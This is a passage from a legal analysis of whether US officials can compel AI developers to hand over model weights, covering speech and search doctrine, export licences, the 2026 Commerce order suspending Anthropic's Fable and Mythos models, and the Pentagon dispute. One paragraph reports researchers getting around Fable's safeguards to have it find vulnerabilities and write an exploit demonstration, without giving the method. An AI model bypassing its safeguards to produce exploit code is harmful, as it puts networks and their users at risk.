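Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, makes the contrary case using *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). The Supreme Court majority indicated in that case that social media companies exercise editorial judgment when they decide which posts to show. A developer makes comparable choices when it trains a model to refuse some requests and answer others in a particular tone, and the weights encode those choices. The government would reply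 that a developer, unlike an editor choosing articles, has never seen most of the answers its model will give. That reply isn't decisive, because the First Amendment also protects video games, whose makers cannot foresee everything a player will do.

Under the most recent appeals ruling, the Third Circuit's *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026), whether code is protected depends on the facts. The case concerned a company that wanted to distribute files for 3D-printing guns. According to the passage quoted by Bearing Arms (2026), a gun-rights site, the judges accepted that the First Amendment can cover code, but not purely functional code that nobody uses or means to use expressively. They dismissed the case because the company had not shown that its files were expressive. Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether code that communicates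 something needs any further sign of expressiveness to be protected.

A developer with secret weights would struggle to meet the Third Circuit's standard because it would have to show that it uses the weights to communicate, while its property claim depends on having shown them to almost nobody. A developer that publishes its weights for researchers to study has a better speech claim, but its weights are no longer secret.

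### Publishing weights and handing them over

The encryption cases involved people whom the government had stopped from publishing, which a deposit requirement does not do. Even if a court accepted everything Paradis argues, the developer would therefore have to rely on a different right, the right not to speak.

The Supreme Court has recognised that right when the government makes people profess a belief, or makes a speaker carry someone else's message in a way that interferes with the speaker's own. A deposit does neither, because the public never sees the files change hands and officials are unlikely to mistake a compulsory delivery for an endorsement of their policies. If officials later retrain their copy to remove its refusals, the developer may be appalled, but its own model will still refuse the same requests.

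Forced disclosure to the government can violate the First Amendment even if the information is meant to stay confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state attorney general the names of their major donors. The state promised to keep the lists confidential, but it had accidentally put nearly 2,000 of them online. The Court worried that donors would stop supporting unpopular causes, and it found that the state rarely used the lists to start investigations.

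A developer could cite *Bonta* to show that a promise of secrecy doesn't by itself make a demand for disclosure constitutional. But *Bonta* concerned donors' freedom to associate, and weights do not normally identify a group of supporters. The claim would be much stronger if officials also demanded records of who used the model and what they asked, since customers might then avoid asking about politics.

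A demand that a developer do new work would raise a harder question about compelled speech than a demand for existing files. In 2016 the FBI obtained an order for Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple argued that this would compel speech, because its engineers would have to write code they objected to. The FBI got into the phone another way and dropped the case before any court ruled on the argument. A developer told to train a version of its model without refusals could make a similar argument, and could add that it was being forced to reverse its own editorial choices.

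### When the government may inspect

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes, though less strictly. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court considered a law that made hotels record their guests' names, addresses and cars, and show the records to the police on demand. A hotel keeper who refused could go to jail for up to six months.

The Court struck down the law by five votes to four. It held that, before complying with such a demand, a business must normally have a chance to have a neutral decision-maker review it. Closely regulated industries are an exception, but the Court noted that it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in guns, mining, and running a junkyard for cars. Licensing and extensive rules were not enough to bring hotels within the exception. The majority said that nothing about running a hotel poses a clear and significant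 risk to public welfare.

Frontier AI has been regulated for less time than hotels, but officials could make a stronger argument about its risks, particularly for a model that can break into computer networks. Even if a court added AI to the list of closely regulated industries, the government would need more than a general claim of danger. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the junkyard case, the Court required a law that gives owners notice of what inspectors may do and limits the time, place and scope of inspections. An agency letter requesting all the weights, with no limit on their use, would not meet that standard.

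The review that *Patel* guarantees offers limited protection, because an agency can usually enforce a subpoena for business records if its demand is relevant, specific and not too burdensome. A developer might therefore get a hearing and still have to let officials examine the model. But the hearing would come before a copy of the weights left the developer's servers, which matters a great deal because disclosing a secret can't be undone.

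Attaching the inspection to a benefit makes it easier to defend. In *Wyman v. James* (1971), the Court allowed New York to stop welfare payments to a mother who refused to let a caseworker visit her home. It considered the visit reasonable, and caseworkers would not enter without her consent. In *Zap v. United States* (1946), a Navy contractor had agreed to let officials inspect the accounts related to its contracts, and the Court held that it had given up its privacy in those records. The Court later vacated the judgment, but it is sensible to let a buyer check the work it is paying for. Neither case suggests that officials may inspect everything a company owns because it wants one contract or permit.

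### Why a copy is more than an inspection

Unlike an inspector, who looks at something and leaves, officials who keep the weights can examine them again later for a different purpose or pass them to another agency.

The government could argue that copying a file takes nothing from its owner. In *Arizona v. Hicks* (1987), a police officer wrote down the serial numbers of stereo equipment that he suspected was stolen. The Supreme Court held that this was not a seizure, because it did not interfere with anyone's possession of the equipment. But a serial number only helps to identify a stereo, while a copy of a model's weights does everything the original does.

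A better comparison is the case of Stavros Ganias, a Connecticut accountant. In 2003 Army investigators with a warrant copied his hard drives to look for evidence about two of his clients. They kept files the warrant did not cover. More than two years later, the government obtained a second warrant and searched those files for evidence that Ganias had evaded his own taxes. A Second Circuit panel held in 2014 that keeping the files so long was an unreasonable seizure. In 2016 the full court upheld his conviction because the investigators had acted in good faith, without deciding whether they had violated the Fourth Amendment.

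The question is still open, but the panel's reasoning applies well to model weights. If testers examine the weights for 30 days on the developer's premises, or take a copy and verifiably delete it afterwards, a court could reasonably call that an inspection. If they keep the copy indefinitely, they need a separate justification, because the tests will be over. A developer that agrees to testing should therefore get the purpose and the deletion date in writing, or officials may say that it consented to everything they did afterwards.

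### The best claim for each kind of copy

| Copy | Speech | Privacy | Best claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed | Almost nothing | Weak until somebody opens it | Property, though the loss may be small |
| Testing | Weak | Good if officials keep the copy or use it for other purposes | Privacy |
| Usable | Weak, unless officials also demand new training | Good, but it misses the main loss | Property |

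Nobody searches a copy that stays sealed, so the developer would have to argue that copying alone is a seizure, which *Hicks* makes difficult. An argument based on property would be stronger, but still weak.

A developer required to hand over a copy for testing objects mainly to strangers examining and keeping its secrets. Its expected financial loss in the running example is only $18 million, so it would do better to ask for limits on the examination than for money.

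If the government demands a usable copy of the model weights, the developer has a stronger claim under property law than under privacy law, because even a perfectly conducted inspection would not entitle the government to run the model afterwards without paying.

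## Export licences for chips and export controls on models

Export licensing probably gives the government more leverage over AI developers than contracts or permits do, because officials can impose the licence requirement themselves and courts cannot review most of their decisions. The Commerce Department used this leverage against Anthropic in June 2026, but it did not publicly demand the company's model weights.

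If officials demanded a usable copy of a model's weights in return for a chip licence, the developer could argue that Congress never authorised such a condition. This is a good argument, but courts accept it only when officials have broken a very clear rule, so the developer would probably have to win on constitutional grounds.

### When a company needs a licence

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 covers goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies it through the Export Administration Regulations. Whether an export needs a licence depends on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they plan to do with it.

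Under rules from 2023, a licence is needed to export the most advanced AI chips to China and dozens of other countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, but not to most close American allies. The developer in the running example would need a licence for its 50,000 chips if its data center were in Abu Dhabi, but probably not if it were in Sweden.

The regulations can treat a transfer of technology within the United States as an export. If an engineer in San Francisco gives controlled technology to a Canadian colleague there, this is a "deemed export" to Canada.

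BIS shares licence applications with the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. Section 4815 of the U.S. Code sets a goal of deciding applications in about 30 days and requires officials to explain any refusal to the applicant.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an is-informed letter, without public notice. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July 2026 that the letters do not necessarily go through the same interagency review as licences (S&P Global, 2026). Imposing a licence requirement can therefore involve fewer officials than granting the licence.

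### What officials may demand

The Act lets Commerce put "conditions or restrictions" on a licence and does not expressly limit what they may be. BIS says in its guidance that it adds conditions to protect national security and foreign policy, for instance when an application describes the transaction too vaguely.

The same part of the U.S. Code allows Commerce to "require and obtain" information that is "necessary to carry out" the Act. The government could argue that this covers weights, because the Act defines technology as a kind of information. If so, Commerce could order a developer to hand over a copy without offering a licence in return. A copy for testing might qualify as necessary if officials needed it to decide whether a model was dangerous enough to control, but a copy for the Pentagon's own use should not, because that use would not help carry out export controls.

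The arms-export statute, which TRAC reproduces, lets the President require a manufacturer to sell a weapon through the US government as a condition of exporting it. The Export Control Reform Act gives Commerce no similar power over civilian technology. This contrast suggests that Congress is explicit when it wants the government to handle the product itself, though it is not conclusive, because Congress passed the two statutes decades apart.

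### What a court can review

A company that loses a federal licence can usually challenge the decision in court as arbitrary. Section 4821 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code removes that option for export controls by exempting them from the Administrative Procedure Act's rules on judicial review. It also exempts them from the Act's rules on public comment.

The export exemption almost certainly does not bar constitutional claims. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), the CIA had dismissed an employee after he disclosed that he was gay, relying on a statute that let its director dismiss anyone he saw fit to. The Supreme Court would not review the dismissal under the Administrative Procedure Act, but it allowed the employee's constitutional claims because Congress must be very clear if it wants to bar them. The export exemption does not mention the Constitution, so a developer could still argue that a demand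 for its weights was an unconstitutional condition, an unreasonable search or a punishment for speech.

Claims that officials exceeded the Act are much harder to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company objected when BIS restricted its access to American goods over allegations of forced labour. The D.C. Circuit said courts can still intervene when officials plainly exceed their powers, but it required the company to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific prohibition. No provision specifically forbids Commerce to ask for weights, so a judge might let the demand stand even if they thought it went beyond the Act.

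A developer that refuses to hand over a copy of its weights and sues will have no licence while the case is pending. If it hands over the copy before suing, it can claim compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, where the government will argue that it agreed to the exchange.

### Whether anyone has a right to export

The government would argue that a developer cannot complain about the terms of a licence it had no right to receive. The cases support this as far as the licence itself is concerned. In *Buttfield*, the 1904 tea case, the Supreme Court held that no one has a vested right to trade with foreign nations. It repeated the point in 1933, when the University of Illinois objected to paying duty on scientific equipment. In *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), officials had revoked a company's permits to import semi-automatic rifles. The Federal Circuit refused compensation because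 the company's plan to sell the rifles in the United States had always depended on those permits.

All three cases are about imports, but the government has at least as much reason to control exports of chips that a foreign army could use. The Commerce Department can surely refuse a chip licence without paying for the lost business. Congress called citizens' ability to engage in international commerce "a fundamental concern" of US policy in the *Export Administration Act of 1979*, but a statement of policy does not create a right.

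But officials never asked Mitchell Arms to give them any rifles. If they had offered to restore the permits in return for a tenth of its stock, the company's lack of a right to import would not have settled whether they could take the rifles without paying for them. *Perry* draws the same distinction. The Texas college teacher in that case had no right to a new contract, but he did have a right to criticise the regents.

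The government's better authority is *Monsanto*, but the trade secrets in that case concerned the pesticides the company wanted to register. A developer's weights contain no information about the chips it wants to ship, so *Monsanto* is a poor fit for a demand for weights in return for a chip licence. It would fit much better if the developer wanted a licence to export the model itself.

### A share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales

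The Trump administration has already traded chip export licences for a share of revenue. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that exports of the H20 to China now needed a licence, although the company had designed the chip to comply with earlier limits. In August it agreed to grant licences, and Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from the Chinese sales. President Trump said he had asked for 20% and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had bargained him down. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any rule requiring the payment.

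Section 4815(c) of the U.S. Code forbids any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The government could reply that the 15% was a price for exporting, not a fee for considering the application. But Congress cannot have meant to stop officials from charging $100 to read an application while letting them charge hundreds of millions of dollars to approve it.

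The Constitution's Export Clause, which says that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State," is a further obstacle. In *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998), the Supreme Court unanimously struck down a harbour charge on exporters, set at 0.125% of their cargo's value. The government called it a fee for using harbours, but a fee has to reflect the service the exporter receives, and the charge rose with the price of the goods. A 15% share of revenue has the same defect, because it also rises with the price of the goods.

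The government could say that Nvidia and AMD paid voluntarily, so there was no tax. Philip Hamburger argues that private consent cannot enlarge the government's powers. His argument is stronger here than it was for property, because the Constitution lets the government buy property but does not let it tax exports at all. A better defence is that the chips are made in Taiwan. If they go to China without entering the United States, they were not exported "from any State".

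That defence is not available for the arrangement's successor. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. The following month BIS agreed to consider licences for these sales case by case, provided that an independent laboratory in the United States tested the chips first, and Trump imposed a 25% import tariff on them. The Constitution allows import duties, but this tariff exempts chips that stay for use in American data centers, so it looks like an export tax collected on import. And because the chips come to the United States for testing, they leave as exports from a state.

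Nvidia and AMD had little reason to challenge terms that reopened a large market, so the two arrangements show what officials are willing to ask for but not whether the law allows it. A developer could also use them to argue that if Commerce cannot charge $96 million for a licence, it cannot collect a usable copy of a model at the same cost to the developer. However, "tax or duty" normally means money, and a court might well find that a demand for software could be challenged only as a taking.

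### Security conditions and the AI Diffusion Rule

Conditions that protect the exported chips are much easier to defend. In November 2025 Commerce allowed G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Such conditions make it harder to divert the chips or lend them to a Chinese firm.

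The Biden administration had tried to set general rules of this kind with the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule limited how many advanced chips could go to most countries, and it let approved companies build data centers abroad if they met detailed security standards. It also put model weights on the control list for the first time. The control covered the unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10^26 computing operations.

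On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The control on model weights has had an odd legal status since then. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, and Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) both describe a policy of non-enforcement, while Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* treats the rule as rescinded.

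The Diffusion Rule treated model weights as something that might be stolen, and tried to keep them in the country or secure them abroad. It never required developers to give the government a copy, so it is a poor precedent for a deposit requirement. It does help the government a little, because a developer that trained a model after January 2025 cannot easily say that it never expected the federal government to regulate its weights.

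### The order of June 12, 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations for defensive cybersecurity.

Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whom Rozenshtein quotes, described this as enabling a cyber weapon and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

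On June 12, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary. It required an "individually-validated license" before any export or transfer of the two models, according to the Bloomberg report that News Times (2026) carried. The requirement covered access by foreign nationals anywhere, including those Anthropic employed. The letter cited a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

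Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and transparent process set out in a statute.

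### Whether Commerce had the authority

Mayer Brown identifies two legal grounds in the letter. The first is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when an item might reach a military-intelligence user in certain countries. The text on PocketLaw lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela and two further groups of countries. It is hard to see how this regulation justifies cutting off a software engineer in Canada.

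The second ground is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The U.S. Code allows these controls on technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process that includes public comment. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office, two House Democrats and two House Republicans asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. Kessler later testified that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to.

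Even if Commerce could control the models, using one over the internet may not be an export, because the customer never receives the weights. The Harvard Law Review essay points out that BIS said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it. BIS took a similar view of cloud software in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, according to Mayer Brown. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and the bill would have been unnecessary if the controls already covered such access.

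The government's best reply, which Rozenshtein raises, is that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they help someone build a cyber weapon. But the letter restricted the models as a whole, not particular answers. Commerce probably had a strong legal argument only where the letter applied to foreign employees who handled the weights directly.

Another objection was based on freedom of information. The main emergency-powers statute, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, generally prevents the President from restricting "informational materials" such as books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay says that export controls lack this limit, but the U.S. Code largely applies it to the Export Control Reform Act too. No court has decided whether a model counts as informational material.

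### What Anthropic promised

Lutnick partly eased the order on June 26. He let listed "trusted partners" use Mythos, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, after the department considered "diversion risks", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that the list included more than 100 companies and federal agencies. Fable remained unavailable.

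On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, citing Anthropic's promises about security and future releases. He reserved the right to reimpose it if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments" (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026, *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). Fable was available again the next day.

Anthropic published a more detailed account of what it would do:

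- give selected government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before release;
- tell officials quickly about serious ways around those safeguards;
- provide staff and computing power for joint security research;
- help to write a voluntary security standard for the industry.

None of this involves handing over weights. The June 12 letter required a licence but did not offer one in return for a copy of the weights, and the public reports of the later letters mention no such demand. Spencer Fane notes that the exact terms of Anthropic's commitments remain undisclosed, so a private request for the weights is possible, but there is no evidence of one.

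The testing that took place suggests that officials could manage without a deposit. Commerce's AI testing centre examined Fable's old and new safeguards before the order ended and agreed that they were extremely strong, according to Anthropic. If Commerce later said it needed a permanent copy to judge a similar risk, the developer could ask why testing without one was no longer enough.

### The customer that sued

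Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. The only publicly known challenge to the order came from an Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. Some of Legion's programmers were Canadians working from Canada. Legion filed *Legion Legaltech v. United States* in federal court in Washington on June 23 and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

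Legion claimed a contractual right to use Fable and argued that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the export statute, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reported. It dropped the suit once it regained access, according to its lawyers in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on Commerce's authority, or on whether a customer could challenge a letter addressed to its supplier.

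If Lutnick had asked for a usable copy on June 20 as a condition of lifting the order, Anthropic would have had a stronger legal position than an ordinary licence applicant. Until eight days earlier, it had been free to sell both models without a licence. If the order was unlawful, withdrawing it would have restored something Anthropic already had, so the withdrawal could not count as a benefit given in exchange for the weights. The order had also stopped Anthropic's American sales in practice, which puts the company closer to the raisin growers in *Horne* than to a company that only wants to sell abroad.

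In practice, Anthropic might still have agreed. It was losing business every day and preparing to sell shares to the public, and a court would have needed time to decide even an urgent case. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the voluntary review process. Even with weak legal authority, such a threat works if the company expects to lose more by waiting for a court than by giving in.

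### Four conditions on 50,000 chips

In the running example, Commerce might attach any of several conditions to the developer's chip licence.

| Condition | Does the Act authorise it? | Best constitutional objection | Would it probably stand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of the foreign data center | Yes | Almost none | Yes |
| Testing copy | Perhaps, if officials need it to judge the risk | Unreasonable search | Perhaps, with a purpose and a deletion date |
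| Sealed copy | Doubtful | Taking, though the loss is small | Uncertain |
| Usable copy | Probably not | Taking without compensation | Probably not, if a court applies more than the *Monsanto* test |

A court would defer heavily to officials on whether 50,000 chips in Abu Dhabi could strengthen a foreign army. It would have less reason to defer on whether keeping a copy of the model weights in Virginia reduces that risk, because the answer depends more on logic than on intelligence reports. Judges do not always separate these questions when the government invokes national security, and this may be the developer's greatest risk.

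The result could be different if the developer also wanted to copy its weights to the foreign site. Sending weights abroad is much more clearly an export than answering a customer's question, and Commerce could require a licence for it with another is-informed letter. The weights would then be the product under review, like Monsanto's pesticides, and officials could more plausibly ask to examine them. But they would need a copy only until the examination ended.

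Commerce could also require a deposit of model weights in return for a smaller benefit. Companies that the administration selects for its American AI exports program get faster reviews of their licence applications, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*. A developer that declined to join would still have its applications reviewed at the ordinary speed, so the exchange would be hard to call forced. That argument would fail if officials let ordinary applications stall.

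### When the chip maker applies for the licence

Suppose the chip maker, not the developer, applies for the licence. The order is worth $1.5 billion, at $30,000 a chip, and Commerce tells the chip maker that it will approve the shipment once the developer deposits a usable copy of its model weights.

The chip maker now has a strong reason to press the developer to agree. A 6.4% discount would cover the developer's expected loss of $96 million, and the chip maker might offer it to save the sale. The government would then get its copy without paying anything, and the deal would look like an ordinary commercial bargain between the two companies.

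If the developer refuses to hand over its weights, the chip maker loses money but none of its own constitutional rights. It might be able to assert the developer's rights in court instead. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court let a beer seller challenge a law that set a higher drinking age for men than for women, although the law discriminated against her male customers and not against her. But a chip maker with many other licence applications pending would probably not want to sue the department that decides them.

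The developer holds the right at stake but never asked the government for anything. To sue, it would have to show that the condition harms it and that a court could remedy the harm. *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025) should help. The Supreme Court allowed fuel producers to challenge California's emissions rules for car makers because fewer petrol cars meant lower fuel sales. The connection is closer here, since the condition targets the developer's own property.

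Commerce might argue that winning would not get the developer any chips, because the department would refuse the licence anyway if it could not have the weights. But in *FEC v. Akins* (1998), the Court held that people can challenge an agency's decision even if the agency might later reach the same result for a lawful reason. The developer is entitled to have officials decide its application without punishing it for keeping its weights.

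Export rules already place duties on people other than the applicant. BIS's *Issuance of licenses* requires the applicant to tell buyers and end users about any conditions that apply to them. For some high-performance computers, the regulations posted on CustomsMobile require a security plan signed by the end user. If Commerce followed that model, it would ask the developer to sign an agreement to deposit its model weights before the chips left the factory.

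If the developer signed, it could much more easily show that the demand was directed at it, but the government could say that the developer had agreed. Boehringer's experience with Medicare suggests that signing under protest may not help. The developer would do better to sue before signing, while it still has the only copy of the weights.

The developer's position is weakest if it only rents computing power from a foreign cloud company that is buying the chips. It might not appear on the licence application, and it could perhaps rent from someone else. Until the cloud company turned it away, a judge could reasonably say that the developer had not yet lost anything.

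## Federal contracts

An agency is most likely to obtain a model's weights lawfully when it is buying the model. It can ask for a copy of the weights as part of the purchase and pay for it, and a developer that dislikes the terms can sell to other customers. If the developer refuses, the agency can buy from a rival, but legal problems arise if officials do more than that.

The Pentagon did much more than that to Anthropic in 2026, after a dispute over how the military could use the company's models. Two federal courts have since disagreed about whether the Pentagon broke the law. Neither case involved a demand for weights, but both affect what officials could do to a developer that refused to hand them over.

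### A buyer's freedom to set terms

The main precedent supporting the government is *Perkins v. Lukens Steel Co.* (1940). Congress had required companies that sold goods to the government to pay at least the prevailing minimum wage in their locality. Several steel companies sued because they thought the Secretary of Labor, Frances Perkins, had defined the locality far too broadly. The Supreme Court threw out the case, reasoning that nobody has a legal right to sell to the government. Like a private business, the government may choose whom it deals with and "fix the terms and conditions upon which it will make needed purchases".

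An agency could therefore announce that it will buy an AI model only if it receives a usable copy. A developer that sells only access would have no better grounds to object than a car dealer that only leases cars would have if the agency wanted to buy one.

*Perkins* does not protect everything an agency might do with a contract. The steel companies mainly objected to an official's reading of a statute, so the Court did not have to decide when a contract term violates the Constitution. Congress has since given bidders ways to challenge terms that break procurement law.

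### A contractor's right to criticise

In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that the First Amendment protects government contractors from having their contracts ended in retaliation for their speech. Keen Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and the county commissioners ended his contract after he often criticised them in public. Courts must balance the contractor's speech against the government's interests as a customer, much as they do when a public employee criticises an employer. The Court left open whether the same protection covers bidders that have never worked for the government.

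*Umbehr* protects what a developer says about a demand for its weights, but not its refusal to hand them over. An agency may stop buying from a developer because it refuses to supply a copy, but not because its chief executive called the demand dangerous on television, unless the remark harmed the agency's work enough to outweigh the right to make it. A developer is likely to refuse and complain at about the same time, so a court may struggle to tell which one prompted the agency's decision.

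### Laws on technical data and software

If a company develops a product with its own money, 10 U.S.C. 3771 bars the Pentagon from requiring it to give up rights in its technical data to bid for or win a contract. The exceptions include data needed to install, operate or maintain the product.

The law probably does not cover model weights. A neighbouring section defines technical data as recorded scientific or technical information, but excludes computer software. A developer could argue that weights are not software, because they are a list of numbers that a separate program reads, and defence procurement rules treat databases separately from programs. The government would reply that weights are software because the program cannot do anything useful without them. The government's argument is better, though no court has ruled on the question.

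If weights are software, the developer can turn instead to the Defense Department's regulations, which have long provided that a company selling commercial software need not give the government more rights than its ordinary customers get, unless both sides agree. That rule would help a developer that sells only access to its model. But officials can change the regulations without Congress, and the Trump administration has been overhauling procurement rules since 2025.

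An agency could get around both protections. It cannot make the rights a condition of the award, but it can mark down a developer that withholds them when it compares bids. It can also ask for a copy of the weights while leaving most of the legal rights with the developer. And the statute does not apply to "other transactions", flexible agreements that Congress lets the Pentagon use for prototypes. The Pentagon used one for its 2025 deal with Anthropic.

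In August 2025 the Pentagon tried to plan for these questions by publishing a guide to acquiring intellectual-property rights in military AI systems, but within five months it was at odds with Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* concludes that the Pentagon's strategy had become "conflicted".

For an ordinary contract, a developer that thinks a demand goes too far can protest to the Government Accountability Office before bids are due. The office normally decides within 100 days, whereas Koontz waited 19 years for his Supreme Court victory. Procurement law allows restrictive terms only as far as the agency needs them, so an agency that wanted a usable copy of the model would have to explain why a subscription was not enough. It would probably succeed if it needed to run the model on a network with no outside connection.

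### The General Services Administration's proposed terms

GSA's first draft of its AI clause would have given agencies an irrevocable licence, but GSA backed away from this in June 2026. The revised clause was also only a proposal, and GSA asked for comments on it.

Even an irrevocable licence would be of little use in a crisis if the developer could switch off the server. To ensure uninterrupted use, an agency would have to ask for its own copy of the weights, or for a sealed copy that a third party would release if the service stopped. Businesses have long made similar arrangements, called software escrow, with suppliers that might go bankrupt. A sealed copy is therefore a fairly ordinary request from a customer, though it would be a very strange condition for a wetlands permit.

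### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it won a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

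That autumn the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to add Claude to its GenAI.mil platform. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

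On February 24, 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. That 1950 law lets the President make companies accept and prioritise defence orders.

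Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, which, read literally, would have stopped an aircraft maker from using Claude to run its payroll.

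Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3, relying on two statutes. The designation was based on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

### The ruling for Anthropic in California

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on March 9, because challenges under one of the statutes go directly to the D.C. Circuit. The other case went to Judge Rita Lin in California. She blocked the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

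Lin held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The government replied that it was reacting to the company's position on a contract term, and would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had never spoken publicly. But Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown, and Hegseth complained of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" in his announcement.

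The judge also declined to apply the balancing test from *Umbehr*, which gives the government more latitude when it acts as a customer. She reasoned that the government had acted as a regulator by barring Anthropic from work with every agency and from private business with defence contractors. She added that Anthropic would have won under that test anyway.

On due process, Lin held that a company has a right to be considered for federal work like any other company. Except in an emergency, the government must give the company notice and a chance to respond before taking that right away while branding it a security threat. A response could have addressed the warning in Michael's memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation. The company's unrebutted evidence was that it could not access, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had deployed it.

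By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped the shutdown theory. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, and that courts should defer to the Pentagon's judgment of that risk. Lin answered that many software suppliers could try the same, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

The designation before Lin also did not meet the requirements of its statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering covert attacks, not open disagreement about a contract. Hegseth had not properly considered less intrusive measures, and the risk assessment had come from the wrong under secretary. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on commercial dealings with Anthropic.

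Anthropic lost its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional authority by ordering every agency to stop using its products. Lin found that the company had not identified a clear limit on the President's power to give such an order. The order was unlawful because it was retaliation, so a President who gave the same order for a lawful reason might be able to defend it. Lin also emphasised that the Pentagon could still choose another supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

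### The ruling against Anthropic in Washington

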